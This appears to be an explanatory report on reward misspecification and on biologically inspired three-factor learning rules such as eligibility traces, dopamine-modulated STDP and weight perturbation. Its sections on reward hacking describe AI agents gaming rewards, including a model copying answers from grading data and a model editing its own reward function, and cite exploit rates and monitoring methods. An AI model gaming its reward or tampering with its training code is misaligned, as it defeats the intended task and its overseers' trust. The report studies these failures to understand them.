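# Whether local three-factor learning rules change how reward misspecification shows up

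## Faulty rewards and the problem of assigning credit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in every situation. The agent learns by changing its policy so that actions followed by high reward become more frequent. In a small example from Grosse and Ba's *Lecture 20*, part of a University of Toronto course, the situation is an image, the action is to name a digit, and the reward is 1 for the right digit and 0 for a wrong one. In 1954, Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated reinforcement learning in a neural network on a digital computer, as Barto (2019) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning*, and Marvin Minsky described an analog version in a doctoral dissertation.

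Digits are an easy case because the reward matches the designer's aim. Usually the designer wants an outcome that is hard to measure, such as a well-driven race or a working program, and has to train the agent on a number that stands for it. An agent can do very well on this number, the measured reward, while doing badly on the intended outcome.

A learning rule turns rewards into changes inside the agent, which in turn change its policy. Nearly all large AI systems use backpropagation, an algorithm that computes each connection's exact share in the result. Neuroscientists have proposed a different family of rules for the brain, called three-factor rules, which change a connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins and one broadcast signal, such as reward. It is not obvious whether two agents trained on the same faulty reward, one with each kind of rule, would go wrong in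 the same way.

### Weights, credit and backpropagation

A neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. The weights together determine the policy, so learning means changing weights. When a reward arrives, the learning rule has to determine whether each weight should go up, go down or stay the same. This is the credit assignment problem, which Minsky discussed in his 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*.

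The credit assignment problem has a spatial part and a temporal part. The spatial part is that thousands or billions of connections are active in producing an action, and most of them have little to do with its success. The temporal part is that the reward may come long after the action that earned it. A chess player who wins on move forty may have won because of move twelve, and a learner that credits only the last move will learn the wrong lesson.

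Backpropagation deals with the spatial side of credit assignment. In one backward pass, it computes how much a small change in each weight would change the objective. Measuring this directly, by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network, would take a million extra runs for a network with a million weights. The backward pass starts at the output, where it computes how much the objective would change if each output unit's activity changed slightly. It uses those numbers and the weights leading into the output to compute the same quantity for the layer before, and so on back to the first layer. The gradient is the resulting list of weight influences, and a small step along it improves the objective more than an equally small step in any other direction. The drawback is that the change in one connection depends on weights and activities elsewhere in the network.

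A reward from the outside world does not fit this scheme directly, since nobody has a formula for how the score of a game varies with the weights. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) addressed this problem with algorithms called REINFORCE, which apply to networks whose units behave partly at random. These algorithms adjust the weights in the direction that most increases expected reward, which is called the policy gradient.

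Grosse and Ba's digit task illustrates the mechanism. Let yₖ be the probability the network gives to digit k. In supervised training, where a teacher supplies the right answer, the correction at the output is tₖ − yₖ, where tₖ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Under REINFORCE it is r(aₖ − yₖ), where r is the reward and aₖ is 1 for the digit the network named and 0 for the others, so the correct answer no longer appears in the formula. A right guess becomes more likely, while a wrong guess earns a reward of 0 and changes nothing. The learner can only strengthen what it has tried, so it must try an exploit before reward can reinforce it.

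In a network with several layers, backpropagation can then carry this output correction back to every weight. The alternative is to make the inner units random as well and send them all the same reward. For standard random on–off units, *Report on Learning Rules for Discrete-valued Networks* (2023) shows that the update from this broadcast reward is still correct on average but very noisy. If expected reward is nearly the same whether a given inner unit switches on or off, the average update for that unit is close to zero. The random variation in reward is then much larger than the average update, and the sign of any single update is almost random. Most inner units in a large network are in that position, so learning takes many more steps. This kind of rule therefore has the same average direction as backpropagation but more noise, whereas other three-factor rules depart from the gradient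 even on average.

### Four terms for failure

Reward misspecification occurs when a measured reward ranks some behaviours differently from the intended outcome. It is a property of the reward, so it can exist before any agent has trained. In a strict sense, it is also close to unavoidable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. Over the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives a learner nothing to learn from. Useful unhackable pairs always exist when agents act deterministically or when only finitely many random policies are available. A possible conflict between reward and intention becomes a failure only when a learner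 arrives at a policy where the two conflict.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Reward hacking, a near-synonym, is behaviour that raises measured reward at the expense of the intended outcome. Some authors distinguish the two. For example, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reserves "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring mechanism and treats specification gaming as the broader class. The distinction matters little here.

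The standard example of a faulty reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which the player is meant to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The learning itself succeeded, since circling in the lagoon earned more reward than finishing the race and the agent learned to do it.

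Goal misgeneralization can look similar from outside but has a different cause. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a system that received correct feedback throughout training but competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case. An agent was trained to reach a coin that always lay by the wall at the end of a CoinRun level, and it kept running to the wall after the experimenters moved the coin. An agent that merely gets stuck in an unfamiliar setting has also failed to generalize, but Shah and colleagues would not call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent isn't competently pursuing a wrong goal.

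The two cases differ in measured reward, which is high for the boat in the lagoon and zero for the CoinRun agent that reaches the wall without the coin. Giving points for progress round the course might therefore have fixed the boat's behaviour, but no change to the reward would help the CoinRun agent, because its reward was already right. That agent failed because its training levels never separated the coin from the wall.

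Real cases can combine both mechanisms. For Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a language model on a series of gameable tasks, beginning with one that rewarded agreement with the user's political views. They then gave it access to a copy of its own training code, a setting in which it had never trained. In 45 of 32,768 trials, the model altered its reward function. A model trained only to be helpful made no such attempt in 100,000 trials. Misspecified rewards had taught the first model to game its tasks, and it generalized that behaviour to a setting those rewards had never covered. The rate was very low, and the researchers had built the setting to make the behaviour possible.

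### Reward hacking in current models

Language models acting as agents that run commands and edit files also hack rewards. Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks that an agent could solve honestly but that also offered a shortcut. One task was to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes roughly eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 did it in two steps by copying the answers from a file of grading data that the instructions had not mentioned. Across the benchmark, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model faced 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of tasks, so small differences between rates near zero mean little.

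Cheating rates still vary widely among newer models. In late 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security startup's public record of safety tests, recorded cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that studies disagree on whether they cheat more often.

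These figures measure a tendency that models have already learned, so they are only indirect evidence about the learning itself. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a model under test receives no reward for its test score. Cheating on a test is evidence of what earned reward during training, because the model carries that behaviour over to tasks that resemble the training tasks.

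They also do not compare learning rules, since the developers trained all these models with backpropagation. The closest they come is a pair of models in Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then tuned V3 mainly on example answers and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was 0.6%, and R1-Zero's was 13.9%. Thaman calls this an association because the models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. Still, the difference makes it plausible that how a network learns, and not only its design, affects its exploit rate.

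### What the learning rule could change

The question of whether the learning rule matters has four parts, which may have different answers: does it change which behaviours are optimal, how likely an agent is to find an exploit, what form the failure takes, or how an observer can detect it?

The common view is that the learning rule doesn't affect which policy is optimal. An optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected measured reward, which depends on the reward and the environment but not on how the agent learns. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly trace specification gaming to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". In the boat race, circling the lagoon earned more reward than finishing, however the agent had learned to steer. But the definition of an optimal policy doesn't determine whether a particular learner will move toward one.

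The same authors do say that the algorithm affects whether an exploit is found. A very good algorithm, they write, may find an intricate solution far from what the designer intended, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to the intention. A weak learner can therefore look well behaved. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes two ways language models came to exploit loopholes in experiments. When models graded their own answers under infrequent audits, they reported dishonestly by chance, were rewarded, and then did it more. When the reward was a crude count of overlapping words in a summary, gaming was rewarded from the start. In the first case, a learning rule could affect either how the model comes to try the exploit or how the exploit is strengthened. The environment could affect both as well. METR found reward hacking more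 than 43 times as common on one set of tasks as on another, perhaps because the models could read the entire scoring function in the first set.

Two agents may also fail in different ways under the same faulty reward. One might settle into the most profitable exploit, as the boat did, and another into a habit that serves neither the measured reward nor the intended outcome. Langosco and colleagues argue that when several goals fit the training reward equally well, the one an agent learns depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, meaning their built-in tendencies to favor some solutions over others. A learning rule is part of the training algorithm, so it could plausibly affect which goal the agent learns.

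METR looked for reward hacking by language models in two ways. Staff inspected runs with abnormally high scores, and a second language model read the first one's output and flagged suspicious passages. In one set of runs, both methods found the same two cases, the second model found two more that the score search missed, and the score search found one that the second model missed. Searching for high scores works only when the misbehaviour raises the score, and reading the output works best when an agent writes out its plans. Language models often do this, but a small network of simulated neurons controlling a robot does not.

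### A one-neuron example

These questions have exact answers in a very small case. Its numbers were calculated for this report and don't come from a published experiment. A single neuron, a minimal example of the random units in Williams's networks, makes one choice per trial. The agent does the intended task if the neuron stays silent and takes an exploit if it fires.

| Neuron | Behaviour | Measured reward | Intended value |
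|---|---|---|---|
| silent (a = 0) | intended task | 1.0 | 1 |
| fires (a = 1) | exploit | 1.2 | 0 |

The exploit pays 20 percent more than the honest behaviour, the same margin by which the boat outscored human players. The neuron has one input, fixed at 1, and one weight w, and it fires with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

At w = 0 the two behaviours are equally likely. A strongly negative weight makes the exploit rare: at w = −4 the neuron tries it about once in 56 trials. Averaged over many trials,

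expected measured reward = 1.0 × (1 − p) + 1.2 × p = 1 + 0.2p

expected intended value = 1 − p.

Every increase in p raises the measured reward and lowers the intended value. Moving from never exploiting to always exploiting raises the measured reward by 0.2 and eliminates the intended value. Because the example has a single weight and an immediate reward, it is clear which connection and which moment deserve the credit, so any difference between learning rules must come from how each rule uses the reward. Adding neurons would reintroduce spatial credit assignment, and delaying the reward would reintroduce temporal credit assignment.

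## How a three-factor rule changes a connection

The one-neuron example leaves out a delay that both animals and simulated networks modeled on brains have to handle. Their neurons communicate by spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long, and a reward may come seconds after the spikes that led to it. Each weight is the strength of a synapse, the contact through which a presynaptic (sending) neuron influences a postsynaptic (receiving) one. A three-factor rule has to link the reward to the earlier spikes at the synapse itself.

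### Joint activity and spike timing

Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, write rules of this kind as

dw/dt = H(pre, post)

Here w is the weight, dw/dt is the rate at which it changes, and H is some function of the presynaptic spikes and the state of the postsynaptic neuron.

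Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, is a version of Hebb's idea in which the order of the spikes matters. In many experiments, a synapse grows stronger if the presynaptic neuron repeatedly fires a few milliseconds before the postsynaptic one, and weaker if it fires just after. Let Δt be the time from the presynaptic to the postsynaptic spike. The usual formula, which Legenstein, Pecevski and Maass (2008), in *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback*, also adopt, is

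STDP(Δt) = A₊ × exp(−Δt/τ₊) if the presynaptic spike comes first

STDP(Δt) = −A₋ × exp(Δt/τ₋) if the postsynaptic spike comes first

The constants A₊ and A₋ set the size of the change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how close together the spikes must be. The asymmetry can be interpreted causally, since a presynaptic spike can help trigger a postsynaptic spike only if it comes earlier.

Neither formula contains a reward. Frémaux and Gerstner illustrate the consequence with an animal in a T-shaped maze. When it turns left at the junction, neurons that represent the junction and neurons that represent turning left are active together. A Hebbian rule strengthens the connections between them whether or not there is food on the left. Because a purely Hebbian learner can't learn from reward at all, it can't learn to exploit a faulty one.

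### The eligibility trace and the third factor

By the time the animal finds the food, the spikes from the junction are over and the same neurons may have fired many more. Three-factor models get round this with an eligibility trace, a temporary mark at each synapse. If c is the size of the trace, then

dc/dt = −c/τ + h(pre, post)

dw/dt = M × c

The term h registers each near-coincidence of spikes, for example with the STDP formula, and moves the trace up or down. The term −c/τ makes the trace fade. With a time constant τ of one second, 37 percent of it remains after one second and 5 percent after three. The third factor M then converts whatever is left into a change of weight. Frémaux and Gerstner fold the trace into H, which now stands for a running average of recent coincidences, and arrive at the general equation for the whole family:

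dw/dt = M × H(pre, post)

The synapse strengthens when the trace and M are both positive, weakens when one is positive and the other negative, and doesn't change when either is zero. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, suggest that the trace is a short-lived state of the molecules at the synapse, which ordinary recordings of synaptic strength don't reveal. They date the idea to the 1960s.

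The trace also lets a broadcast signal have local effects. M may reach every synapse in a region, but it changes only those where both neurons were recently active. On a single trial, many of the synapses it changes will have had nothing to do with the reward. Over many trials, the changes to these synapses tend to cancel, while synapses whose activity regularly accompanies reward keep changing in one direction. Legenstein and colleagues tested this in a simulated network of 4,000 neurons by sending one reward signal to all 142,813 synapses between excitatory neurons. The signal rose when one chosen neuron fired and fell when another did. The first neuron came to fire more and the second less, while the average rate of 20 other randomly chosen neurons stayed the same.

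Backpropagation almost fits the same equation. Gerstner and colleagues point out that it needs a separate third factor, Mᵢ, for each neuron, computed as a weighted sum of the errors in the next layer. In a broadcast rule, every neuron receives the same M, so each neuron's contribution becomes clear only over repeated trials.

### One trial in numbers

*Solving the distal reward problem through linkage of STDP and dopamine signaling* (Izhikevich, 2007) presents the best-known model of this kind. Its third factor is the concentration of dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release widely in the brain when an animal receives an unexpected reward. Izhikevich's patent application of the same title (2012) sets the time constant at 1 second for the trace and 0.2 seconds for dopamine. The arithmetic below was done for this report and isn't a published result. It uses those two constants and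 a dopamine pulse of 0.5 micromolar, as in the version of the model that *Dopamine modulation of spike-timing-dependent plasticity for spatio-temporal spike pattern detection* (2026) tests. The STDP window fades over 20 milliseconds and A₊ is 1, so trace and weight are in arbitrary units.

Suppose the presynaptic neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the postsynaptic one. The trace jumps to exp(−10/20) = 0.607. Two seconds later, when the reward arrives, it has faded to 0.607 × exp(−2) = 0.082. The dopamine pulse and the trace now decay together, and the weight grows in proportion to their product at each moment. Added up over time, the product comes to

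0.5 × 0.082 × 1/(1/1 + 1/0.2) = 0.0068

and the weight rises by that amount. Had the reward come after one second, the increase would have been 0.0186, and after five seconds only 0.0003. If the spikes had come in the opposite order, with A₋ equal to A₊, the same reward after two seconds would have lowered the weight by 0.0068. The rule strengthens or weakens the synapse according to spike timing and reward, with no test of whether this synapse helped to earn the reward.

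A small part of the change doesn't depend on reward. Izhikevich's model includes a constant background of 2 nanomolar dopamine, which acts on the trace for as long as the trace lasts. In the example, this background adds about 0.0012 to the weight even without a reward, which is more than a reward after five seconds would add.

The model also has to keep the trace intact while the animal waits. Izhikevich's neurons fire about once a second, and two such neurons fire within 50 milliseconds of each other by chance only about once in 20 seconds, so random spikes seldom disturb the trace. In a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, Izhikevich picked one synapse and delivered a reward one to three seconds after its two neurons fired in the right order within 10 milliseconds. That synapse grew to the maximum strength the model allowed, while the other 79,999 excitatory synapses did not, though they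 received the same dopamine. But the mechanism depends on sparse firing. Izhikevich expects it to fail when a behaviour corresponds to a general rise in firing rates rather than to precisely timed spikes, because high rates produce many coincidences in both orders.

### What the third factor can stand for

The equation leaves M open. Frémaux and Gerstner distinguish five choices, each of which produces a different kind of learning.

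| Third factor M | What it represents | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| R − ⟨R⟩ | reward minus mean reward | covariance rule |
| δ | temporal-difference error | temporal-difference learning |
| R | raw reward | gated Hebbian learning |
| S | surprise or novelty | learning of unexpected events |
| constant | no information | ordinary Hebbian learning |

When M is constant, a three-factor rule effectively becomes a two-factor rule. Legenstein and colleagues show that their reward-modulated rule then reduces to standard STDP, with the constant setting only the speed of learning. When M signals surprise, learning can happen without any external reward. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who happens to grab a toy hanging over the cradle and finds the new sights and sensations satisfying. An agent with such a third factor can learn behaviour that its measured reward never reinforced.

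When the third factor is reward minus mean reward, the result is a covariance rule, so called because the average weight change depends on how far reward and joint activity at the synapse rise and fall together. The weight therefore tends to grow if reward is usually above its mean when the two neurons are active together, and to shrink if reward is usually below it. The learner has to estimate the mean, called the baseline, from experience, and the rule doesn't work as intended until that estimate is accurate. Covariance rules are also slow, typically needing thousands of trials, because each update is mostly noise.

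The temporal-difference error compares two successive predictions. A critic estimates the value of each situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Leaving aside any discount for distant rewards, the error is

δ = reward received + value of the new situation − value of the old situation

Suppose the critic values a corridor at 0.6 and the junction at its end at 0.9. When the animal reaches the junction, δ is 0 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and recently active synapses strengthen even though no food has appeared. A rise in predicted reward can therefore reinforce an early step in a long sequence. The critic learns from measured reward, so in the boat race it would come to value the approach to the lagoon, and δ would reinforce steering toward the lagoon before the boat reached any targets.

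Temporal-difference learning can succeed within a few trials if the presynaptic neurons already represent the situation well. Once the critic's values are correct, δ averages zero and learning stops. A covariance rule, by contrast, learns properly only if its third factor averages zero. In everyday language, both kinds of M are "reward minus expected reward", so they are easy to confuse when reading recordings of dopamine neurons.

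### Which rules follow from an objective

R-max is the name Frémaux and Gerstner give to three-factor rules derived by asking how a weight should change to increase expected reward. The derivation applies the policy gradient, as REINFORCE does, to neurons that spike partly at random. For the one-neuron example, the update has the same form as in the digit task:

change in w ∝ R × (a − p)

With p = 0.5, firing yields a measured reward of 1.2 and changes the weight by +0.6, while silence yields 1.0 and changes it by −0.5. The average change is +0.05, which equals the slope of expected measured reward at that point, 0.2 × p × (1 − p), as the derivation requires. If the neuron first subtracts a baseline of 1.1 from the reward, firing changes the weight by 0.1 × 0.5 and silence by −0.1 × −0.5, both +0.05. The baseline removes the noise without changing the average, so on average the neuron moves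 toward the exploit with or without it. These figures were also calculated for this report.

In a spiking network, the trace plays the role of a − p. It records the number of coincidences minus the number expected from the presynaptic input. A coincidence counts only if the postsynaptic spike follows the presynaptic one, since a later input can't have caused an earlier output. Subtracting the expected number leaves R-max with no unsupervised bias. *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning* notes that this works only if the synapse has an unbiased estimate of the postsynaptic neuron's firing rate at each moment.

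Researchers built reward-modulated STDP (R-STDP) by taking the two-sided STDP window measured in biological experiments, adding an eligibility trace, and multiplying by reward minus a baseline. The trace doesn't subtract the expected number of coincidences, so the baseline has to prevent bias as well as reduce noise. If the baseline differs from the mean reward for the current task and stimulus, the rule acquires an unsupervised bias and can drift in a direction that reward doesn't support. With the correct baseline, the average update is a covariance between reward and a Hebbian term, as in R-max. But the two rules have different Hebbian terms, so the R-STDP update need not be the gradient of expected reward. Derived and heuristic rules also overlap. Florian (2007), in *Reinforcement learning through modulation of spike-timing-dependent synaptic plasticity*, began with an analytical derivation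 and arrived at learning rules that involve reward-modulated STDP.

Frémaux and Gerstner use Izhikevich's model as their example of gated Hebbian learning. The model broadcasts positive reward without subtracting a mean. To stop every synapse from growing, Izhikevich made the weakening side of the STDP window slightly dominant, so that dopamine on average lowers all weights except those whose coincidences reliably precede a reward. This works well for singling out one synapse, but it isn't based on a calculation of expected reward. Izhikevich also suggests a variant in which dopamine below the background level counts as punishment.

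The fourth rule, TD-STDP, uses the temporal-difference error as its third factor. Frémaux, Sprekeler and Gerstner (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning Using a Continuous Time Actor-Critic Framework with Spiking Neurons*, began with an objective for the critic, the squared difference between its estimates and the true values. The gradient of that objective contains the true values, which no learner has, so they used the critic's own estimates instead. The resulting rule, TD-LTP, counts only coincidences in which the presynaptic spike comes first. This approximation has no general guarantee. A similar rule for discrete steps is known to converge, and they consider it reasonable to expect the same in continuous time, though they had no proof. TD-STDP replaces the derived window with the two-sided one from experiments, and it also worked in their simulations.

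Of these rules, only R-max follows the gradient of expected reward exactly, but that doesn't make it the best learner in practice. In *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space*, Vasilaki, Frémaux and colleagues (2009) studied a family of rules with one adjustable parameter, ranging from a strict policy gradient to a naive reward-modulated Hebbian rule. A simulated rat had to find a platform hidden under the surface of a pool. The strict policy gradient rule failed, while a version with some Hebbian bias learned the task within 20 trials, about as fast as real rats. They attribute the failure to how the simulated rat chose its direction, which depended on the position of a stable bump of activity in a ring of interconnected neurons.

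### Evidence for eligibility traces

Well before anyone had measured a trace, theorists assumed from behaviour that traces last about a second. For example, a baby reaching for a bottle may succeed only on the third attempt, with each attempt taking about a second. A trace much shorter than a second would be gone before the milk arrives, while a much longer one would give the two failed attempts almost as much credit as the successful one. Gerstner and colleagues put the useful range for a simple action at about 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds.

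The reviewed experiments follow a common design. Experimenters make the two neurons connected by a synapse active together, wait, and then supply the candidate third factor. If the synapse changes only when both events occur and the delay between them is short enough, some trace of the joint activity must have lasted at the synapse until the third factor arrived.

| Brain area | Third factor | Effect | Measured window |
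|---|---|---|---|
| striatum | dopamine | strengthening | works 1 s after pairing, not 4 s |
| visual and frontal cortex | noradrenaline | strengthening | works at 5 s, not 10 s |
| visual and frontal cortex | serotonin | weakening | works at 2.5 s, not 5 s |
| hippocampus | dopamine | weakening turns into strengthening | works at 1 min, not 10 min |
| hippocampus | long electrical discharge in the receiving neuron | strengthening | a few seconds before or after input |

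The striatum matches the theory best. It helps to select actions, and it receives both sensory information and dopamine. Gerstner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yagishita and colleagues released the transmitter glutamate onto individual synapses and made the postsynaptic neuron fire three spikes just afterwards. In each trial they paired these events ten times in one second and used light to trigger a 0.3-second burst of dopamine at various delays. After 15 trials they measured the volume of the spine, the small swelling that carries the synapse. The spine grew most when dopamine began during the pairing. Dopamine that began one second before the pairing or four seconds after it had no effect. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) gives the striatal window as roughly 0.3 to 2 seconds. That range is timed from the start of the one-second pairing and the table's figures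 from its end, and the two agree once this difference is taken into account.

The cortical results support traces in general, but not the idea that dopamine carries reward. In visual cortex, noradrenaline and serotonin were effective, but dopamine was not. The synapses also appear to have two traces, one for strengthening and one for weakening, each with its own third factor and duration. A model with a single trace and a signed M treats strengthening and weakening as one process.

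In the hippocampus, which is important for memory of places, the time scales are harder to interpret. Brzosko and colleagues (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, applied dopamine after the spike pairing had ended. A pairing that would normally weaken the synapse strengthened it instead. But the pairing took about eight minutes, and the dopamine stayed for about ten, much longer than a natural burst. Gerstner and colleagues suspect the result reflects the process that makes memories permanent, where marks at the synapse last about an hour, more than learning which action to take.

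The last row of the table can be read in two ways. Bittner and colleagues, who ran the experiment, think that incoming spikes alone set the trace. On that view the rule is not Hebbian, because the receiving neuron need not be active when the trace is set. Gerstner and colleagues think that the input also had to raise the receiving neuron's voltage, and they predict that a single weak input would leave no trace. Controlling that voltage during the input could show which reading is right.

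These windows are short compared with the delays over which animals can learn. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* (2024) contrasts a synaptic trace of a few seconds with behavioural experiments in which the effect of a delayed reward takes tens of seconds to fall by half. So traces alone can't explain all learning from delayed reward. A critic that responds to intermediate cues, or neurons that keep firing through the delay, could account for some of the rest.

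The product M × H is a simplification. Blocking dopamine receptors in the striatum prevents STDP, which is equally consistent with multiplication by zero and with an on–off gate. Distinguishing the two would take measurements at many dopamine levels. In cultured hippocampal neurons, added dopamine turned weakening into strengthening when the postsynaptic spike came first. A positive M multiplying a fixed STDP window can scale the usual changes but can't reverse them. Most models also assume that a negative third factor reverses the direction of learning, but in 2016 Frémaux and Gerstner found only limited experimental support for this.

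### What dopamine signals

The standard account holds that dopamine neurons broadcast a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. The main support comes from recordings by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, in which monkeys' dopamine neurons fired in response to rewards and also to cues that predicted them, consistent with δ. Causal evidence comes from experiments on blocking, in which an animal that already predicts a reward from one cue normally learns little about a second cue presented alongside it, because the reward is no longer a surprise. Frémaux and Gerstner cite work in which experimenters artificially triggered dopamine in this situation and the animals did learn about the second cue. Dopamine, the third factor, was enough to drive learning even though the reward was no better than expected, which is one reason researchers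 compare addiction with reward hacking.

It is more doubtful that every synapse receives the same signal. Gerstner and colleagues describe midbrain dopamine neurons as highly diverse in their responses. Dopamine appears to carry information about reward in the lower part of the striatum and about novelty in its tail. If novelty contributes to M, the signal that trains an animal's synapses depends on more than the food or juice that the experimenter counts as reward. An animal that keeps returning to a new but empty corner of its cage might then be following its third factor correctly.

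A uniform pulse of dopamine can affect different connections differently. In the rule that *Competing neural representations of choice shape evidence accumulation in humans* (2023) uses to model the striatum, the weight change depends on the trace, the dopamine level and the type of receiving neuron. *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles* (2025) compares three ways of combining dopamine with spike timing and finds that no single one is best for every purpose. In these models, dopamine is still a broadcast signal, to which each cell has a fixed, specific response. This is much less specific than backpropagation, which computes a separate error for each neuron.

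Models also differ in how they explain prediction-error-like dopamine activity. Temporal-difference models usually assume that the brain already has a suitable representation of the time between a cue and its reward. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (2024) presents a model called FLEX, which learns that representation and does not use the temporal-difference rule. Each synapse has two competing traces, one for strengthening and one for weakening, and dopamine acts on them only when it departs far enough from its usual level. An earlier version (2023) states the assumption that background dopamine leaves weights unchanged, whereas in Izhikevich's model it changes them all the time. Under FLEX, dopamine activity can resemble a prediction error without the brain having to compute one by the temporal-difference method.

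Other theories depart further from the standard account. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which bases a hypothesis about autism therapy on prediction errors, lists attentional, Bayesian and retrospective causal models among the alternatives. In a retrospective model, the animal works backward from a reward to whatever probably caused it, instead of predicting forward from each cue. The dispute matters a good deal for any argument that treats an animal's behaviour as evidence about how a reward-trained three-factor agent will fail, but it matters less for designing artificial agents, because the designer chooses M.

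## Other brain-inspired ways to assign credit

The designer of an artificial agent can change more than the third factor. Many learning rules send each neuron or layer its own signal but still avoid full backpropagation. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) sorts these rules into six families by the source of the signals that drive each synapse. When the reward is faulty, that source matters less than which quantity a rule increases and how closely its weight changes follow the true gradient of that quantity.

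Most of these rules try to avoid weight transport, the step in backpropagation where the backward pass multiplies errors by the network's own forward weights. A biological synapse carries signals one way, and neuroscientists doubt that it could send information about its strength to the neurons upstream. The rules are "local" to varying degrees. *NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule as local in space if an update uses only signals available at the synapse, and local in time if it uses only information available at the current step. The paper also uses "local" more loosely for rules that use information from a whole layer.

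The small worked examples in this section are calculations made for this report, not published results.

### When an update improves an objective

A weight update can be useful without equaling the gradient. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, give the condition for small steps. A step raises the objective if the products of each weight's change and the corresponding gradient entry add up to a positive number, which means the update lies within 90 degrees of the gradient.

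Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient of measured reward is (3, 1). An update of (1, −2) moves the second weight the wrong way, but reward still rises because 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1, which is positive. The same update would also raise many other objectives, such as one with gradient (1, −1). Bredenberg and Savin conclude that a rule is best described by the family of objectives it improves, and that picking one of them reflects the theorist's preference. A rise in measured reward during training therefore doesn't prove that the rule optimizes measured reward.

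The rules below fall into three groups.

- Unbiased rules equal the gradient of the global objective on average, though any single update may be far off.
- Distorted rules depart from that gradient even on average, but often stay within 90 degrees of it.
- Layer-wise rules give each layer an objective of its own, which may or may not serve the global one.

The distinction between unbiased and distorted rules is less sharp than it looks. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (2024) considers updates that equal the gradient multiplied by a symmetric positive definite matrix, which stretches some directions in weight space and shrinks others without reversing the overall direction. It shows that every continuous-time rule that improves a score can be written this way, and conjectures that the same holds for any sequence of improving updates. Such a matrix never turns a nonzero gradient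 into a zero update, so the distortion alone can't make learning stop where the gradient is nonzero. But the result covers only rules that improve the score, and a distorted rule may not.

### Perturbing weights or neurons

The most direct way to estimate a gradient is to try random changes. In weight perturbation, every weight receives a small random nudge ξ, the network performs the task, and the learner compares the reward R′ with the reward R it earned without the nudges. The update is

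Δw = η × (R′ − R) × ξ / σ²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the nudges. Each synapse needs only its own nudge and one broadcast number. The rule uses no knowledge of how the network is wired.

The gradient estimate is unbiased because the nudges are independent. For small nudges, R′ − R is approximately the sum of each weight's nudge times its entry in the gradient. Multiplying that sum by one weight's nudge and averaging over many trials cancels every term except that weight's own. On any single trial, the other terms remain as noise.

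Weight perturbation gives very noisy estimates of the gradient in a large network. Inoue (2026), in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST*, shows that for very small nudges to the weights, the expected squared error of one estimate is d + 1 times the squared length of the gradient, where d is the number of weights. Inoue's smaller network for recognizing handwritten digits has 784 inputs, 100 inner units and 10 outputs, or about 79,500 weights, counting biases, so the typical error is about 280 times as long as the gradient. Averaging P independent estimates divides the squared error by P but takes P extra runs.

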